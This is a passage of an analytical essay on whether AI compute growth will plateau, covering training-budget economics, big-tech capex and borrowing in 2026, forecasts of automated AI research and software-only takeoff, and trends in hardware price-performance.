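Here p is the price of a token and E is price-performance in FLOP per dollar. As before, 6nd is the training compute and 2nt is the compute for serving customers. Larger models trained on more data are better, and customers pay more for their tokens, so the result depends on how strongly price responds to quality, which the parameter γ describes. At γ = −1, the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so every doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price.

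Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow each year, assuming that algorithms become 3x more efficient a year.

| How the price responds to quality | Chips improve 1.37x a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (γ = −1) | 7.6x | 4.7x |
| With the logarithm (γ = 0) | 4.1x | 3x |

The formulas give 8.6x and 4.8x in the first row, but this does not affect the argument. Hao and Merrill compare these ceilings with the 5x yearly growth in training compute. They conclude that present growth can be profitable only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, and that it would be too fast in every version of the theory if hardware stalled.

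But the ceilings apply to growth in dollars, while the 5x figure is growth in FLOP. Dividing by the 1.37x improvement in chips gives growth of about 3.65x a year in dollars, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 3.5x. If chips stopped improving, a developer could keep raising its budget at that rate under the more generous ceiling, but keeping compute growing 5x a year would require spending to grow 5x a year, which is above both ceilings.

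Spending below a ceiling can still be unprofitable, and Hao and Merrill believe they can tighten theirs. The ceiling is very loose in the logarithmic case. There, the equations imply that the best training budget rises only with the logarithm of quality, so it grows by a roughly fixed amount each year. The theory therefore supports rapid growth in spending only if customers value better models almost in proportion to their quality.

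A shortage of data would change the result. If a developer has already used all the data it can get, its best training budget is proportional to D²/E, where D is the amount of data and E is the amount of compute a dollar buys. With D fixed and chips improving 1.37x a year, the budget should shrink by 27% a year, because the same training run keeps getting cheaper. Developers can partly make up for the shortage by using compute to generate more data. The theory leaves out this option, as well as competition and the possibility that better models speed up research.

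### Capital spending and its forecasts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on lasting assets, here mainly data centres, chips and networking. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year and will probably spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to NDTV Profit. Asianet Newsable reports that the bank UBS, looking at AI capex more broadly, expects $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028.

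| Capex in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, Wachter and Wachter | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | – |
| Four companies, without Oracle, Fitzgerald and NDTV Profit | – | – | 720–740 | 1,040 | – |
| All AI capex, UBS | – | – | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

Spending grew 69% in 2025 and is growing by close to 100% in 2026. The forecasts imply growth of about 40% in 2027, and UBS expects only 7% in 2028. Spending would then nearly level off, without a crash. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the boom may be about to peak because lenders are becoming reluctant to lend, according to NDTV Profit (November 2026).

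The forecast of a plateau in 2028 is weak evidence that one is coming, because analysts have a poor record of predicting this spending. According to a Barron's analysis published in Mint (2026), analysts have raised their forecasts for the five companies' 2027 fiscal years by an average of 183% since first making them. The usual revision over the past decade was 33%. The forecast for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Even a revision of the usual size would lift UBS's forecast for 2028 to $2 trillion, 43% above its current forecast for 2027.

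SpaceX, which is outside the usual group and now builds the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, also intends to raise its capex, from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. However, analysts underestimated spending while companies kept announcing larger budgets, and they could equally miss a fall.

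If capex stopped growing, the growth of compute would slow gradually, because the stock of equipment keeps growing as long as new purchases exceed what wears out. With Wachter and Wachter's spending figures and 25% depreciation rate, the five companies' stock grows by 59% in 2026 and 51% in 2027. If capex then rises by 7% in 2028 and stays flat, the stock still grows by 29% in 2028, 17% in 2029 and 11% in 2030, and compute grows faster than the stock because chips improve. The sudden drop in Nesov's 2025 calculation is therefore unrealistic for the industry as a whole.

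### Construction times, power and memory

It may also start to take longer to turn money into compute. Epoch AI bases its argument about construction schedules on lead times, the delay between planning a project and using it.

| Investment by one developer | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
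| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates from these cases that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. These delays add up as investors wait for returns at each stage. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and this had been growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, for average growth of about 1.5x a year. Training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

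The length of the delay is uncertain. In its closing remarks, Epoch AI gives a central estimate of eight months per tenfold increase, not a year, and thinks four months is plausible. Individual projects vary even more. The first Colossus data centre took xAI 122 days to build, while Meta's Hyperion will take four to five years.

Events in 2026 support only part of the argument. Investors did not wait for returns. Wachter and Wachter note that Microsoft's commitments to leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. The company was therefore committing itself years ahead. But construction did take time. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Meta had spent $89.5 billion on unfinished projects, mostly data centres, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה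 מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026), and these have yet to earn any money.

Power is more likely to delay growth than to end it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the power needed for frontier training will double every year, but that AI data centres will still use only about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030. The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular site on time, since large American power plants have usually taken two to six years to build.

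Globes reports that memory chips have become expensive enough to reduce demand for personal computers, and IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) warns of higher memory, server and energy costs. When prices rise, growth in capex overstates growth in compute. If the price of a complete system rises by 10%, a budget that grows by 40% buys only about 27% more systems.

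Developers or governments may also halt training because they consider a system unsafe. Such a pause would slow progress even while money and chips were still plentiful, so it is a different cause of slowdown than a spending plateau.

### Cash and borrowing

Until 2026 the largest companies could pay for their data centres from their own earnings. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) analyses both for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026 their operating cash flow rose by 29% to $542.9 billion, but their capex doubled to $556.9 billion. Their free cash flow fell from a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion, the first deficit in data that go back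 to 2011.

The companies' free cash flow worsened during the year. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), which relays figures from Binance Research, reports a $32 billion deficit for the five companies in the third quarter alone. This implies that they still had a surplus in the first half. Of the four largest spenders, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon was short $33.5 billion and Alphabet $9.1 billion. Finance.ua reports that Meta was short $2.1 billion, its first deficit since it went public in 2012. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes how Meta's share price fell sharply even though its earnings otherwise looked strong.

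The companies have already cut share buybacks, their easiest source of extra cash, by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. They paid another $37 billion in dividends, so they have little left to cut. If operating cash flow continues at the same rate for the rest of 2026 and grows by another 29% in 2027, it will reach about $930 billion. That is roughly $160 billion less than Wachter and Wachter expect the companies to invest.

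Capex can therefore grow much faster than 29% a year only with money from lenders or new shareholders. Growth of 29% would still be far faster than the economy's. Combined with Nesov's 1.42x improvement in price-performance, it would make compute grow by about 1.8x a year, which is half as fast as 3.3x by the logarithm rule. So a refusal to lend would halve the pace of growth, but compute would still grow faster than hardware price-performance improves, as long as the companies' other businesses kept prospering.

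Lenders have supplied a great deal of money so far. CryptoPotato puts AI-related dollar-denominated bond sales at about $419 billion by mid-October, 90% more than in all of 2025. Murugaboopathy reports that Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and IT-Online reports that Oracle borrowed $43 billion in its 2026 fiscal year.

Borrowing costs have risen more for some companies than for others. According to Globes, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and received orders for about $115 billion. Its 40-year bond pays 1.05 percentage points more than US government debt, while a similar bond from Alphabet pays about 1.33 points more. On $100 billion of debt, that difference costs $280 million a year, which is trivial compared with a capital spending budget of $200 billion.

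Meta is in a weaker position. The rating agency S&P has changed the outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative and expects a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027. Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD will together buy $4 billion of the shares. When suppliers help finance their customers' purchases, sales are a less reliable sign of demand.

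Smaller companies pay much more to borrow. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, saw the yield on its debt rise from 7.62% to 8.36%, NDTV Profit reports. But UBS estimates that such specialised cloud companies account for only about 8% of AI capex, against 80% for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. It expects delayed projects and mergers, not a general collapse. The credit market in late 2026 shows that lenders have begun to distinguish between borrowers, which is how a limit would first appear, but not that they are about to stop financing the largest companies.

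### What customers pay

Whether lenders keep lending depends on revenue. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, every dollar of equipment must earn about 40 cents a year, 25 to replace what wears out and 15 for investors. Alphabet and Amazon together invested $223 billion in 2025, which would have to earn about $89 billion a year. Both have cloud businesses that rent computing power to other companies. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 103% to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud and by 39% to $46 billion at Amazon's AWS. Their combined quarterly revenue was about $28 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $114 billion at a yearly rate.

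The increase in sales is larger than the amount that the 2025 investment has to earn. This test is generous because it ignores the cost of electricity and staff, which the revenue must also cover, but it also counts some equipment that serves advertising or Amazon's shops and earns no cloud revenue. The test will be harder to pass for the next round of investment, because the two companies plan to invest about $420 billion in 2026, which would have to earn another $168 billion a year.

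Cloud revenue is the best sign in these accounts that other businesses are adopting AI, but much of it comes from the AI developers themselves. Jessica Wachter, one of the economists behind the investment model, finds this reassuring. She told Barron's, in the article Mint carries, that the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI proves people will pay for AI, and that these developers are the cloud companies' customers. But the developers also pay their cloud bills with money from investors, so cloud revenue would fall if investors cut that funding. Adding cloud revenue to developers' revenue also counts some of the same dollars twice.

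The developers' revenue is large but poorly documented. Anthropic's was running at about $47 billion a year in May 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. If the reports are right, each company is already earning at about two thirds of the $100 billion annual rate that Nesov thought one of them might reach before 2030. But such figures are usually calculated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, which is a fair estimate for the year only if customers stay, and they exclude costs.

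If the two developers' combined revenue of about $135 billion triples within a year, in line with the trend in *AI in 2030*, it will reach about $400 billion. Under the earlier assumptions about depreciation, the five large companies will own about $1.5 trillion more equipment at the end of 2027 than in 2022, and that equipment will have to bring in more than $600 billion a year. Even if the developers spent all their revenue on computing, other customers and uses would have to supply a third of that amount. This is possible, but it leaves little room for a slowdown in sales.

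UBS would expect a lasting downturn in investment if it saw signs such as slower revenue growth at AI developers, idle cloud capacity, and falling prices that fail to attract enough new use. It would also lower its forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute, or if larger investments stopped producing better models. But cloud sales growth sped up in the third quarter of 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that growth rose from 43% to 48% at Microsoft's Azure, from 82% to 103% at Google Cloud and from 47% to 62% at Oracle's cloud business, and that customers were ordering more capacity in advance.

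The older businesses that pay for much of the construction look less secure. NDTV Profit reports that revenue from Google's search engine grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first. People were searching more, but Google earns less from AI answers than from its traditional results pages. If AI reduces search profits faster than it adds new ones, Alphabet will have less cash for data centres when it needs more.

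## The view that AI-run research makes the present industry obsolete

Search profits and bond yields matter to AI progress as long as people invent the methods and companies have to buy more chips to apply them. On the third view, AI systems will soon take over the inventing. Progress would then depend much less on how fast budgets grow, and much of what today's companies own or plan would lose its value. The AI Futures Project and the research organisation Forethought have both modelled this in detail. The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI agents automate AI research by 2027.

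### How the loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) supposes that AI systems can do all the software work in AI research, from posing questions and designing experiments to training the next model, and that nobody adds any chips after that point. If progress still speeds up, the result is a software-only takeoff, driven by better algorithms with little or no new hardware. The assumption about chips is deliberately strict, since companies would in fact keep buying them.

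The loop starts when a developer finishes training a model and uses the same chips to run it. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token of training data, and producing a token takes 2 per parameter, so the compute of one training run can produce three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the same compute could produce 108 trillion. If training took 100 days, the chips could spend the next 100 days running about 1.25 million copies, each writing ten tokens a second. Chips produce text less efficiently than they train, so the real number is lower. Eth and Davidson estimate hundreds of thousands of copies for the leading models of early 2025 and expect many millions within a few years.

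These copies then look for better algorithms. Suppose they find one that halves the computation each copy needs. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, and the larger team looks for the next improvement. The developer could instead use the gain to train a more capable model, which would make each researcher better.

At first, it would take many copies to do the work of one expert. Early systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months with human researchers, and they guess that automated research would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

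### When growth speeds up

Better algorithms become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, but each improvement also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Eth and Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The team starts with one researcher, and its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the team needs three months and then four and a half, so progress slows.

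If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and by this arithmetic infinitely many fit within eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the team doubles each time, so progress speeds up whenever the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two.

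For the general case, let R be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of the software. Define r as the number of times A doubles when R doubles, so that A is proportional to R^r. The number of researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to A, and so is the rate at which research accumulates:

dR/dt = c × R^r

Here c is a constant. Dividing both sides by R gives the percentage growth rate, c × R^(r−1). This rate rises as research accumulates if r is above 1, stays the same if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. Growth therefore accelerates when each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

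Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
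| Time to a 32-fold gain | 300 | 150 | 73 |

Even in the slowing case, progress is fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimate, very roughly, that better software and more compute together were improving leading AI systems about 64-fold a year in 2025. A 32-fold gain in ten months from software alone would be close to that pace, and it would start from systems that could already do AI research.

At r = 3, every later doubling would happen within the first 81 days, so something outside the formula must eventually stop the growth. Software can presumably get only so much out of a given chip, and r would fall as researchers approached that limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit lies just above human ability. They also note that large teams duplicate some of their work, which would bring both the fast and the slow cases closer to steady exponential growth.

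Analysts can estimate r before research is automated, because the same ratio applies to human researchers. They divide the growth rate of an algorithm's efficiency by the growth rate of the research behind it. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, each of which Eth and Davidson think might double r. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

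That guess depends heavily on the two adjustments, and the range for image recognition already includes values below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because it rests on weak data and misspecified models. Human researchers also had more chips for their experiments every year, so some of the progress attributed to their efforts may be due to more compute.

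### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project separates coding skill from research taste, while Forethought's formula combines them. Coding skill lets a company run experiments sooner. Research taste is the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates how AI systems acquire both skills and tracks their progress through a series of milestones.

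| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

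The group originally predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

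This date depends surprisingly little on present conditions. If today's uplift is only 1.2x, uplift minus 1 is five times smaller, but the milestone comes just one year later. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it to early 2030. The group also extrapolates revenue, and Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because he got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons. However, he chose the parameters for all three methods himself, so the agreement may partly reflect what he already expected.

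Once AI can do all the coding, faster coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of chips for its experiments. The fastest simulated takeoffs then depend on taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments. If AI systems' taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding.

A reader's comment on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* quotes a proposal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for training taste. A model could practise predicting whether an improvement that works in a system with 100 million parameters will still work in one with 10 billion. Developers can check each prediction by training the larger system.

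The simulations range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until the company gets more compute. In late 2025, Eli Lifland's parameters gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. In his own forecast he raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the simulations leave out automated chip design and manufacturing. That still left a 40% chance of it taking more than three years. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds to the simulations the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

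### What would become obsolete

Finished models would lose their value first. Suppose r is 0.7 and developers use the whole 32-fold gain from the first ten months to make training cheaper. The $500 million frontier run that Bengio and colleagues describe would then cost about $16 million to repeat. A company that had borrowed to train such a model would have little advantage over a much smaller rival that knew the new methods.

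Today's training methods would also become obsolete. Developers now teach models many skills through reinforcement learning on tasks that people build by hand. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how engineers at Mechanize, a company that supplies such tasks, spend about a week on each one to fix a single failure they have observed in a model. Automated researchers could write the tasks themselves, which would leave companies like Mechanize without a business. If they also found a way for models to learn more from less text, the estimates of a text shortage would no longer apply.

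Hardware is in a better position, because new algorithms still have to run on something. A building with cooling and a power connection is useful whatever software runs inside it. If each chip can do the work of 32 times as many researchers, it becomes more valuable, provided that companies still want all that work done. Chips designed around present models are at more risk than general-purpose ones. Chip factories are probably the safest asset, since new ones take years to build and even excellent AI engineers would need existing factories to make the first chips they design. A takeoff could therefore ruin companies whose main asset is a model and save some that seem to have built too many data centres.

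Measures based on compute would also become much less informative. Many proposals for regulating AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Eth and Davidson warn that such thresholds would soon be out of date in a software-only takeoff, because training a dangerous model would take less and less compute.

Forecasts based on spending have the same problem. In the 2025 projection in *Slowdown After 2028*, cheaper hardware takes 22.6 years to deliver another 2,000-fold increase in compute. Eleven doublings of software efficiency would raise effective compute by about as much. If the first doubling takes 30 days, all eleven take eleven months at r = 1 and six years at r = 0.7. If the first doubling instead takes six months, which is roughly the pace human researchers had reached, all eleven take 36 years at r = 0.7, longer than cheaper hardware would take. The initial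 speed of automated research can therefore matter as much as r. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats it as a separate parameter, along with the distance to the limits of software.

### Takeoff before the plateau or during it

If AI systems take over research while budgets are still growing, the slow period never happens. The leading companies would get more chips and better algorithms at the same time, so a takeoff that would have stalled with a fixed stock of chips might continue.

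A takeoff could also begin years after budgets level off, if today's methods lack something essential and someone eventually finds it. Nesov suggests that the missing piece may be continual learning. He notes in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* that language models already reason 100 to 1,000 times faster than people but still learn only through retraining. Most inventions build on earlier ones, so a model that can't absorb its own discoveries soon gets stuck. If a major advance required 50 discoveries in a row, and each required a new model that took a month to produce, the advance would take more than four years. A model that learned as it worked and needed one day for each discovery would finish in 50 days.

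This is also where Nesov disagrees with the AI Futures Project. He argues that better research taste can't produce a fast takeoff by itself, because a model that chooses excellent experiments still has to wait for the next round of training to build on the results.

A takeoff during the slow period could be abrupt because the hardware would already be in place. If price-performance grows 1.4x a year, a flat budget buys a training system five times as powerful after five years and 29 times as powerful after ten. Someone who found the missing method in the tenth year could use all of that compute almost immediately, without raising money or waiting for construction. The chips would be busy serving customers, but their owners would reassign them if the new use were worth more. A later discovery would cause a larger jump. Outsiders would have little warning, since spending and chip orders could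 stay flat until the discovery.

Commenters on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* give two reasons to expect a milder outcome. One thinks that people and AI systems will make incremental progress on continual learning quite quickly, so there may be no single discovery to wait for. Another suggests that a new design might cause a sudden but limited jump, producing a mild superintelligence that looks for a further breakthrough and fails to find one.

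### Forecasts of automated research and of the plateau

The AI Futures Project now expects the takeoff to come before the plateau. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought its forecasts forward in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. OpenAI has set a target date for an automated AI researcher, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may fail completely to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated the odds of an AI building its own successor, The Decoder reported in May 2026.

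Other forecasts concern general ability. Metaculus, a website, collects predictions from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, and published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
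| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

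The institute's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. Combining this estimate with the institute's dates gives roughly a 40% chance that such AI arrives by 2050.

The expected dates of a plateau fall in the middle of this range. UBS expects one in 2028, Nesov first projected 2028 or 2029, and in Wachter and Wachter's model it could come around 2030. Nesov's revised projection puts the largest slowdown after 2032. With the construction delays that Epoch AI expects, growth would slow gradually until 2035.

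If the AI Futures Project is right, takeoff will come before even the earliest plateau, but only by about a year. The group has often revised its forecasts by more than that. At the end of 2025 it made its date for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027.

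These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They are linked to the plateau dates, because a long delay to automated research could cause a prolonged drop in funding.

A delay could be long. In August Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He has since shortened his forecast, but the August figures imply that if coding still needed people in January 2030, there would be a 50% chance that it still did five years later.

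Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel only at AI research, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asks about every kind of office work. Both dates could be right if AI takes over its own research soon and then needs two decades to learn everything else. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval, but concedes that its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

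### Whether automated research leads to general ability

Reed argues that AI-run research need not make the present industry obsolete. He believes AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most jobs. The internet contains a great deal of finished code, so a model that learns to predict code also learns to program. For most other work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Claude, Anthropic's model, can write persuasively about the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

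One common reply is that automated researchers would invent algorithms that learn from much less data. Reed answers that such algorithms don't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. For example, no company has records that show which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Others reply that AI systems could practise in simulations, but Reed doubts that the systems could tell whether they were improving at the real task. Even in coding, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. Simulations also cannot supply information that exists only once people make choices, such as whether customers want a product they have not yet been offered.

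He calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. AI systems confined to a data centre would keep getting better at their tests without getting much better at anything else. On this view, general ability comes from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time and money in each industry.

Continual learning is the most serious challenge to Reed's argument, because a system that learns quickly on the job would not need to practise beforehand. He replies that researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, because developers can withhold whole subjects from training, such as an unfamiliar game or programming language, and measure how quickly each algorithm learns them. Such tests would not cover running a company,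 but they would favour algorithms that learn new things quickly.

Nesov, in comments under *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, suggests a way to general ability that needs no new learning algorithm. When a model fails in an unfamiliar situation, it could design simpler exercises with checkable answers and train on those. One failure can yield many exercises, so a shortage of records matters less. But the process is slow and works badly in fields such as philosophy, where checkable exercises are hard to find. It also requires the model to encounter the unfamiliar situation, which mostly happens when people use it for real work.

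AI research is easy to practise because a researcher can measure within hours or days whether a change lets a small model reach the same score with less compute. Automated researchers could run the same tests entirely inside a data centre. Automated research could therefore make today's models and training methods obsolete even if Reed is right about general ability. AI companies would then have extremely efficient algorithms but would still need customers to find out, industry by industry, what their systems could not yet do. The spread of AI to the rest of the economy would still depend partly on revenue and investment, so a spending plateau would slow it.

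## How fast computing gets cheaper when budgets are flat

The case for a long slowdown assumes that, once budgets are flat, a dollar will still buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before, until about 2050. Small errors in this rate matter because they compound. Over ten years, the computation a dollar buys grows 29-fold at 1.4x a year, but only sixfold at 1.2x.

### What the estimates measure

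Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reports performance per dollar for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work. It measures performance by each chip's theoretical peak speed, and its prices exclude electricity, cooling and buildings.

A data centre's other costs come to nearly as much as its chips. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov puts the cost of a site with 100,000 H100s at about $49,000 per chip. This includes $33,800 for the servers and the chips in them, about $10,000 for the network, and about $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling. The H100 alone costs $26,000 to $30,000, depending on the year. If a new chip is twice as fast at the same price and power, price-performance doubles for the whole site, because the same building can do twice the computation. If a new chip halves in price but is no faster, the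 site costs only about 29% less.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips alone, weighted by what buyers spent | 2023–2025 | 1.49x |
| Nesov | Complete training systems | 2024–2026 | 1.42x |
| Pilz and colleagues | Hardware of the leading supercomputers, without buildings | 2019–2025 | about 1.3x |

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter, covering 24 types, by what buyers paid. The 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is 1.36x to 1.66x a year. A 2,000-fold rise would take about 25 years at the low end of that range and 15 years at the high end.

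Growth was very uneven within those three years. It was 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average largely reflects one change of chip generation. The average also rises when buyers switch to more cost-effective types of chip, even if no chip improves. Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in these data, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Still, a longer comparison gives the same rate. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, an improvement of 1.49x a year over nine years.

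Pilz and colleagues find slower growth because the leading systems use increasingly expensive chips. Performance per chip rose 1.6x a year, but hardware cost per chip rose about 1.2x. Including electricity costs would not change the result much, since they also find that performance per watt improved 1.34x a year, which cut the power needed for a given amount of computation by a quarter annually.

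A rate of 1.4x is therefore a fair summary of recent years. But those were boom years, and some of the gains behind that rate can't happen again.

### Gains that repeat and gains that happen once

Smaller transistors have been the steadiest source of progress, because they fit more circuits on the same area of silicon. One commenter estimates that performance per area grows about 1.35x a year, roughly 1.25x from denser transistors and 1.1x from better chip design. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that 16-bit performance has grown 36% a year, and also attributes this to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

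But denser transistors are not necessarily cheaper. Asterisk magazine reported in 2023 that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and then rose. It predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2030, because heat makes very small transistors switch at random and light can't print much finer patterns. The commenter expects a gentler slowdown, with density growing 1.1x to 1.2x a year. Stacking circuits in layers could increase density without shrinking transistors, but the layers trap heat.

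Much of the doubling in price-performance between 2024 and 2026 came from packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. A Blackwell chip contains two pieces and performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁵ for the single-piece H100, so each piece is only 1.25 times as fast as an H100. But by Nesov's figures, the cost of a complete system fell from about $45,000 per piece to $27,500, which multiplied price-performance by a further 1.64. The larger share of the gain therefore came from paying less for each piece and the equipment around it. Designers can join more pieces, but the savings on surrounding equipment shrink as silicon becomes a larger part of the cost.

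Networking has also improved, but the gain will be hard to repeat. Blackwell racks connect 72 chips closely enough to run one very large model together, whereas a standard H100 server connects eight. Larger racks will help less, because 72 chips are already about enough for the models that developers can afford to train.

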